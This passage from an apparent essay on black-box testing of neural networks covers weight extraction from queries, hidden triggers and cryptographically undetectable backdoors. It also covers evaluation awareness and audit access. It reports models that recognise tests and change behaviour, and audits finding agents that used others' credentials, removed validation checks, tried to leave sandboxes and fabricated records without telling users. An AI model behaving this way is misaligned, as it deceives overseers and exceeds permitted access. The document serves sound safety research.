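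Carlini and colleagues had to undo any reordering and rescaling of neurons before they could compare the recovered weights with the originals. For some networks, they could not match the weights even though the outputs of the original and recovered networks differed by less than $10^{-13}$ on almost all inputs. They suspected that ReLU networks have equivalences beyond reordering and rescaling.

### Deeper networks and unknown architectures

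The position of a bend does not determine which side of it the unit is active on. The functions $\max(0,z)$ and $\max(0,-z)$ bend at the same place and differ only by $z$, which other units can supply. Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of sides in a layer, which is infeasible for a layer of 256 units because there are $2^{256}$ combinations. Canales-Martínez and colleagues instead tested each unit separately. They nudged the input in two opposite directions, chosen to affect that unit much more than the others. The output changes more on the unit's active side, because an inactive unit passes on no change. On a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights, finding all the sides took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

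That experiment recovered only part of the network, because it took the rest of each unit's weights as given. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that the existing method for finding those weights failed beyond the third layer. They corrected several faults in it and recovered networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each from queries alone. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the output had a relative error of at most $3\times10^{-5}$ on three quarters of the input region. The recovery took about 300 million queries, or some 44,000 per parameter, compared with 30 for the largest network in the table. With 16 units per layer, the recovery stopped at the seventh layer because rounding errors had accumulated.

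The digit network shows that the percentage of weights recovered can be misleading. Liu and colleagues recovered 99.7 per cent of the weights that can affect the output, but the missing ones affected it on a quarter of the input region. More than nine tenths of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, so a few gaps in the deeper layers barely lower the percentage.

About a hundred of this network's weights had no influence on the output in the tested region, so no queries there could have revealed them. Eight others did affect the output, but the method could not recover them. A weight between two units cannot be detected at a bend where the earlier unit is off, and for these eight weights the earlier unit was off at every bend of the later unit. Examining twice as many bends did not help. Such a weight still changes the slope where both units are on, so the data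 contain information about it that the method does not use.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the need to know the number of layers and their widths. They guess a width, run part of the recovery, and check for signs that the guess is wrong. For example, if a layer has 64 units and they assume 66, the next layer's weights end in exactly two zeros, because the two extra units contribute nothing. The largest network they report in detail has two hidden layers of 64 units. Recovering it took between 8 and 14 million queries, with an output error of at most about $2\times10^{-8}$. The method applies to fully connected ReLU networks, and Shen and colleagues leave convolutional layers and more complex architectures to future work.

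### Coarser outputs and smooth units

Class labels can be enough to recover a network, even without the scores that determine them. The boundary between two labels lies where their scores are equal, so an experimenter who can adjust the inputs finely can locate it precisely and measure the network's linear pieces along it. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports the first recovery of this kind, for networks with up to 100,000 parameters. For deeper networks, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) gives results for four or six hidden layers of 16 units and identifies accumulating numerical errors as a difficulty. Making outputs coarser does not generally prevent recovery by itself, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites work that reaches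 this conclusion for rounding.

Many language models use smooth units, which have curvature but no bends. For a smooth unit $\varphi(w\cdot x)$, the matrix of second derivatives is $\varphi''(w\cdot x)\,ww^{\mathsf T}$, which determines the direction of the weights $w$ only up to sign. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, estimated this curvature for one block of an image classifier from 8,193 queries and used it to recover the directions of the hidden weights. The average cosine between recovered and true directions was 0.92 for one type of unit and 0.94 for another, corresponding to angles of about 23 and 20 degrees. This is much less accurate than the almost exact recovery of small ReLU networks.

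Hasan and Vassilev also built a replacement block from the recovered directions by fitting the remaining parameters to further queries. With this block, the classifier chose the same label as the original for more than 92 per cent of images. The experimenter had to know the block's design and query it in isolation from the rest of the network. Rounding or noise in the outputs made the recovery much worse, but adjusting the spacing of the queries raised the average cosine to more than 0.9 again.

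These methods cannot yet recover a complete language model. The largest networks described here that have been fully recovered have about 100,000 parameters, while a small language model such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 80,000 times as many. The methods also need tiny input changes, which text prompts do not allow. Researchers have recovered one part of a language model, the final matrix that turns its internal state into scores for tokens, but only up to a change of basis, as *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes. The state of a linear system has the same ambiguity.

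### Choosing the inputs

All these recoveries rely on the experimenter choosing each input based on earlier outputs. The problem is much harder with a fixed set of records. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite Blum and Rivest's 1993 result that even deciding whether any two-layer, three-unit network fits a given list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

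Language models also do better as experimenters when they can choose their inputs. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave GPT-4o, now an old model, three kinds of black box to explain: short programs, rules for generating strings, and an equation from economics. With random examples, GPT-4o's scores stopped improving after about ten, while a statistical method designed for each task kept improving with more. When GPT-4o could choose further queries, its scores kept rising. They rose less when it received the same queries and answers as ready-made observations, so part of the benefit came from testing its own guesses.

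Scoring these explanations was difficult because a black box can have several correct descriptions. For the programs and string rules, Geng and colleagues had a second language model compare GPT-4o's description with the true one. A description that gives the right outputs by a different procedure could get a lower score under this method. Running the two descriptions on the same inputs would test only whether they compute the same function.

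### The gearbox argument

In *Gears vs Behavior*, Wentworth imagines a closed box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams fit statistical models to a huge number of measured rotations, and the combined winner predicts the wheel's rotation with great accuracy. But it cannot tell whether the box contains three gears or five. If the gears are in a single row and have $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ teeth, the wheel turns

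$$\frac{N_1}{N_2}\cdot\frac{N_2}{N_3}=\frac{N_1}{N_3}$$

times for each turn of the crank, so the middle gear cancels. Two extra gears in the middle cancel as well, and they reverse the direction twice.

Wentworth calls a model "gears-level" if opening the box could prove it wrong even when all its predictions about behaviour are right. A model learned purely from behaviour is not gears-level, because it doesn't specify what is inside the box. Experimenters could recover ReLU networks from queries because they knew what kind of parts to expect. Without that knowledge, the same query results would be equally consistent with a program that stores the location of each bend and the slopes around it.

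Prior knowledge makes it possible to infer a good deal about a system's internals from its behaviour. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found that they were slightly unfair. The physicist E. T. Jaynes later combined the counts with knowledge of how people make dice, and concluded that one die was a little shorter between the faces 3 and 4 than along its other axes. Measuring the die with callipers would test this conclusion. Similarly, if the motion of a gearbox's wheel does not depend on earlier rotations of the crank, the gearbox probably contains no flywheel. A step test supports the same kind of conclusion about memory in a network.

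The argument also depends on what counts as behaviour. Five gears are heavier than three and have more friction, so someone who measured the force on the crank might well tell the boxes apart. The boxes are equivalent only if rotation is all we measure. An evaluator who treats two models as equivalent should therefore state which outputs they compared, and whether these included, for example, the probabilities of words the models did not choose.

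Looking inside a system is most useful when conditions change. All the gearbox data might come from people turning the crank by hand, and then somebody attaches a motor. The box might also have a switch, never used before, that disconnects the gears. Wentworth's real-world example is the Phillips curve, a relation between unemployment and inflation that held for almost a century. In the 1970s both were high at once, after central banks had changed their policies and people had come to expect more inflation. Economists who had modelled those expectations had predicted that the relation would break down.

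### Structure and meaning

One distinction, inspired by system identification, divides knowledge about an agent into three kinds. Black-box knowledge is the complete map from inputs to outputs. White-box knowledge is the algorithm that produces this map. Structured white-box knowledge also includes what the parts of the algorithm do or mean, such as which part holds the agent's beliefs and which part holds its preferences.

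Complete access at one level gives complete knowledge of that level, at least in principle, but moving up a level requires assumptions. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and an experimenter can choose among them by preferring the simplest or the most useful for the task. Preferring simplicity works much less well for meanings. A chess program that wins its games might want to win and choose its moves well. It might equally want to lose and always choose the worst move for that purpose. In symbols, if $R$ is the value of a move to somebody who wants to win, then

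$$\arg\max_m R(m)=\arg\min_m\,\bigl(-R(m)\bigr),$$

so both descriptions predict the same move $m$ every time, and they are almost equally simple.

Ruling out the strange description requires a richer idea of what the labels mean. For instance, an evaluator could require that a part labelled "beliefs" changes quickly when the agent receives new information, while a part labelled "preferences" changes slowly. An evaluator with access to the internals can test this. Recovering a network's weights from queries provides none of these labels. Someone who downloads an openly available model already has every weight and still has to work out what the weights do.

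### When an evaluator needs the internals

Behaviour is strong evidence of how well a system performs under familiar conditions, because a margin of error from randomly sampled cases holds whatever is inside the model. If two networks give the same output for every input, their internal differences don't matter to the people who use those outputs. Wentworth concedes that behavioural models can predict very well with abundant data, as long as neither the inputs nor the system changes.

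Input-output data can answer some questions that seem to be about a network's internals. For example, an evaluator can test whether a lending model uses an applicant's age by changing the age in an application, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the decision changes. But two models may give the same wrong answer, one because it doesn't encode the right answer and the other because it encodes the right answer but doesn't output it. If their outputs never differ, only evidence from inside the networks can distinguish these cases.

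A network's internals also matter when tests cover too few of the inputs it will receive, because the untested inputs may include a hidden trigger. Access to the weights helps only if the evaluator can use them to draw conclusions about those inputs. This is easy for the one-unit network, whose formula gives the output for every $x$, but much harder for a language model.

Networks with identical behaviour can behave differently after the same modification. For example, providers often round weights to save memory. Rounding to whole numbers leaves $3\max(0,2x-1)+1$ unchanged, but in the equivalent network $6\max(0,x-0.5)+1$ it changes 0.5 to either 0 or 1, which moves the bend to $x=0$ or $x=1$. Nobody could have predicted this difference by testing the original networks. An evaluator without the weights has to test the rounded network again, while one with the weights can calculate the new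 function directly.

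## Rare behaviours and networks that recognise a test

Step tests, frequency sweeps and fitted models all rest on the assumptions that a system behaves between the test points much as it does at them, and that it responds the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. Amplifiers and thermocouples usually satisfy both assumptions, but a neural network can violate either.

The linear model of the oscillator failed beyond the amplitudes used to fit it. The first assumption can also fail inside the tested range, where the experimenter has no such warning. Three ReLU units are enough:

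$$y=\max(0,z-1)-2\max(0,z)+\max(0,z+1),\qquad z=1000\,(u-0.505).$$

The output is 1 at $u=0.505$ and falls to 0 within 0.001 on either side. An experimenter who tests every level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 records 101 zeros.

To rule out such a spike, the experimenter has to know how steep the response can be. If the output never changes by more than $K$ per unit of input, its value anywhere between two tests a distance $d$ apart is within $Kd/2$ of its value at the nearer test. For the spike, $K$ is 1,000 and the bound is 5, which is too loose to exclude anything of interest. Tests alone cannot establish $K$, because a steeper spike could always fit between two of them.

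### What 10,000 correct answers show

A tester who can't cover all the inputs can sample them at random instead. If the network fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n .$$

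Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 10,000 trials, the bound is about 0.03 per cent, which allows 300 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

The derivation uses no information about the network's internals, so it works for any network. But $p$ is the failure rate on the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose a model always fails on Welsh tax forms, which make up one in 100,000 of the test distribution. A sample of ten thousand random prompts has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such form, in which case the tester will correctly report a failure rate below 0.03 per cent. An accountant who sends one Welsh tax form in every 50 requests will see a failure rate of at least 2 per cent.

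As with standard errors, near-copies of a prompt may add no information, so 10,000 prompts made from 100 templates may support a bound no tighter than 3 per cent. Missed failures also loosen the bound, which doubles if the grader overlooks half of them.

### Triggers that random tests will not find

A hidden trigger is a pattern in the input that switches a network to a different behaviour. A trigger of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of

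$$50{,}000^{10}\approx10^{47}$$

possible sequences. A random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 991 sequences of this length, so 10,000 such prompts have about a one in $10^{40}$ chance of including the trigger. The rule of three still holds here, because the failure rate on random prompts really is below 0.03 per cent. It offers no protection against someone who knows the trigger and can cause a failure every time.

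Searching for a long trigger is hopeless only when a partial match has no effect on the output. If each correct token moved the output a little, a tester could try all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keep the one that moved it most, and go on to the second. Finding all ten tokens would take at most 500,000 queries.

*Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a network with this property that the trading firm Jane Street built as a puzzle. The network takes a piece of text and outputs 0 for almost every input, including the sample input "vegetable dog". Its designers chose the weights by hand. The network calculates the text's 16-byte MD5 hash and compares it with a stored code.

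The last layers apply the spike's three-unit formula to each byte of the hash, with $z$ as the difference between that byte and the corresponding stored byte. A matching byte contributes 1 and any other byte contributes 0. The final unit subtracts 15 from the total, so it is active only if all 16 bytes match, and 15 matches give the same output as none.

There are $2^{128}$ possible hashes, so a random text has about a one in $3\times10^{38}$ chance of matching. The network therefore looks like a constant to a black-box tester. Its gain is zero for every step, sinusoid and random input the tester is likely to try, and the model "always 0" passes validation on new data.

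Jane Street published the weights, and a student named Alex used them to solve the puzzle. He first tried to calculate a suitable input with general-purpose solvers, but the solver did not finish even after he simplified the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. He then saw that the layer widths repeated in 32 identical periods, which suggested a hash function. He ran common hash functions on his own test texts, and the MD5 results matched the values in the second-to-last layer.

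The weights contained the stored code but not the text that produces it, so Alex had to guess the text. He succeeded because the designers had chosen two English words and left hints that they had done so. A list of the 10,000 most common words was too short, but a longer one worked. If the designers had chosen a long random text, he would have known exactly what the network computed and still been unable to make it output anything except 0.

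Alex also found that the network calculates the hash incorrectly for texts longer than 32 characters, which the designers had not intended. Ordinary output tests would not have revealed this, because an incorrect hash gives an output of 0, as a correct one almost always does.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a trigger can be as hard to find as a cryptographic key. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. If the company is dishonest, it can add a backdoor. It can then use a secret key to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the network approves the loan.

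Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, though much of cryptography depends on it. Under this assumption, for every procedure that trains a classifier, there is a way to plant a backdoor with two properties:

- It is black-box undetectable. No efficient algorithm that can only query the network can distinguish it from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial.
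- It is non-replicable. Examples of altered applications do not help anyone without the key to alter another.

The construction uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The backdoored network treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. An extra component checks the signature and, if it is valid, overrides the network's decision. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original differ.

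This remains true for someone who has the weights. The construction doesn't hide the extra component, so someone reading the weights might find it and become suspicious. But they would be in the same position as Alex with a long random text.

Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem concerns a backdoor in networks with one hidden layer of cosine units, where the hidden layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output weights. The dishonest company follows the training procedure exactly but tampers with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even given the weights and the training data. But this backdoor is easy to copy because the company activates it by adding the key to the input. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change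 can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

Both theorems are about what a dishonest trainer can do, and neither implies that ordinary training produces such backdoors. The networks in the second theorem are far simpler than a language model. If their assumptions hold, the theorems still rule out a general test that certifies any classifier as free of backdoors.

A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages the network's output over copies of the input with random noise added. This cancels the effect of alterations much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger alteration, and stronger noise makes the network less accurate on unaltered inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 follow-up by Goldwasser and others, *Oblivious defense in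 ML models*, which also aims to remove backdoors without detecting them.

### How often models recognise a test

The second assumption fails if a network responds differently when it is being tested. A language model can do this without a secret key, because test prompts often look different from real ones. Researchers call the ability to tell them apart evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured models' ability to recognise a test by showing them 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. They chose the questions separately for each model and used the share of "evaluation" answers as the score.

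Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested had the highest value. On an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues (2025) found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

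Asking a model whether a conversation is a test may make it more likely to answer yes. If this raises the scores of both kinds of transcript equally, AUROC does not change, just as $d'$ does not change when an observer becomes more willing to say "yes". Writing style is harder to deal with, because some apparent recognition of tests may be a response to style. In the real conversations, the identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use.

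These figures come from asking models, whereas *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined what models do unprompted. It compared how six models behaved in a safety test about respecting warnings and in comparable real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones, depending on the model.

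A model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another's internal activity in English, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. They used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated recognition of a test in more than 5 per cent of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of the evaluations the model almost never mentioned one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it examined, a simple classifier trained on internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

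### How recognition changes behaviour

People usually worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which The Decoder summarises, supports this. The models covertly broke rules more often when the researchers removed signs of test recognition from the models' reasoning, and less often when the researchers added such signs.

Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite in all six models, which respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. How a model interprets the test's purpose seems to matter more than whether it recognises the test. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts where their reasoning identified the right objective, but in 22.8 per cent where it identified the objective as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In those cases they presumably treated the warning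 as one of the malicious instructions.

Those two percentages show only a correlation, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models that they were being evaluated did not significantly change their performance. Telling them the correct objective or a wrong one shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions. The comparison with real use is less certain because the test cases only approximately matched the Codex cases.

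*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they mentioned a test. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A voltmeter also changes what it measures, because it draws a small current that lowers the voltage. An engineer who knows the meter's resistance can correct the reading, but no general correction is available for language models, since the effect of testing differs in size and even direction between studies. A tester has to measure the effect for each test by comparing the results with behaviour in real use.

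A biased test can still be good enough to compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. With six models, this is modest evidence that the test ranks them correctly, but it does not justify using a model's success rate in the test to estimate its rate in real use.

### Would a model recognise a sinusoidal test?

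A model can probably recognise a regular series of near-identical prompts if they share a context. If every prompt gets a fresh context, the model never receives the series, so only the wording of a single prompt can reveal the test. MathBode's wording probably does, because few people need to solve an equation with a 16-digit coefficient and put the result after the word "FINAL".

When the inputs are sent in a single conversation, the network can detect the series, and a sinusoid is a conspicuous pattern. Repetition doesn't prove that the inputs are a test, however, because companies also send models thousands of near-identical requests. Li and colleagues dropped one of the questions used in earlier work because it assumed that real requests always come from a person, which would mislabel requests from automated systems such as email sorters.

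Li and colleagues scored transcripts one at a time. Neither they nor Hsu and Arnesen studied series of this kind, so the question may well be untested. A simple experiment could test it directly. An experimenter could run the same requests in sinusoidal order in one conversation and in random order in another, add logs from a real automated service, and ask after 5, 20 and 60 requests whether the conversation is a test. If the sinusoidal order got higher scores than the random one, the regularity itself would be a clue.

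A model's recognising a test would matter less when measuring arithmetic than when measuring safety, because the correct answer to an arithmetic question is the same in a test and in real use. The model could still take more care in a test, or deliberately do worse. An experimenter can make recognition less likely by putting the varying number into ordinary documents, such as invoices, and sending them in random order. Differences between the documents add variation to the responses, so reaching the same precision takes more prompts.

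### Testing with real conversations

Inputs from real use address both assumptions. They follow the distribution of that use, so the rule of three gives a bound on the behaviour's rate there, and they contain fewer signs of a test. OpenAI takes conversations from its services, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. When a model acts as an agent, its actions would have real effects, so a second language model simulates its tools' responses, using recorded responses and a snapshot of the files.

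OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that an environment is simulated, and that later models may recognise a simulation that seemed realistic to earlier ones. Replies kept from the original conversation are another clue. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations with new ones from the model under test, but the original author's style still affected the scores.

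A sample of real conversations is also unlikely to include rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 will miss it 99 per cent of the time. Last month's conversations may not represent next month's either, because users and tasks change.

### Searching for failures

A tester can look for failures adaptively instead of sampling. OpenAI does this by giving AI auditor agents a large amount of computing power. The agents change a task or its environment, observe the model's response and use it to plan the next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and tried to leave a restricted environment to recover lost data. Another model made up replacement records and did not tell the user.

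An auditor who picks inputs because they are likely to cause a failure can show that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. For the same reason, finding no failures in 10,000 such attempts does not show that the failure rate is below 0.03 per cent. OpenAI turns the failures it finds into fixed tests that can be used to compare models.

An adaptive search also needs responses that show whether it is getting closer. If a model takes one shortcut under mild pressure, the auditor can use that response to choose the next inputs. Jane Street's network gives no such signal, and for Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor, the theorem rules out any efficient search without the key.

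### The debate over black-box audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. They distinguish black-box access from white-box access, which includes the model's weights, its internal activity and the ability to train it further. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

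Casper and colleagues argue partly that nobody can guarantee anything about a black box from a finite number of queries without further assumptions. The rule of three is consistent with this, because its guarantee depends on random sampling from the right distribution. They add that auditors' choice of inputs biases the results, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. An auditor with only black-box access also cannot test a model separately from the filters around it, so a safe reply may come from the filter.

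White-box access would let an auditor calculate which small changes to an input bring the model closer to failing, and retrain the model briefly to see whether a suppressed ability returns. It can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, an auditor testing whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics can only collect examples in which it does not, if limited to black-box tests. If no classifier can predict from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model cannot adapt to this difference.

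Developers worry that such access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work through an interface that never releases the weights, or on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. They concede that no one yet knows how to analyse large networks thoroughly, and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

Google took the opposite view in 2021. It told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

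*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more. It says that black-box tests work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat, carry less risk of leaks, and give results "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". Hsu and Arnesen's results contradict this last claim for models that respond differently in tests.

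More access does not remove every limit, since Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor is undetectable even with access to the weights. But that result requires a dishonest trainer and a particular type of network. Internal access has already produced evidence about test recognition that the outputs did not contain, as in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

Some developers now grant more than black-box access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can use versions of the model saved during training, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

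Internal access also becomes more important as outputs become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

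Like other instruments, these monitors need calibration, and networks with known hidden behaviour could serve as references. Hua and colleagues (2025), for example, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. If a monitor missed half of the known cases in such a model, finding no cases in a new model would give little reassurance. Even a monitor that detected every known case might miss a behaviour that arose in some other way.
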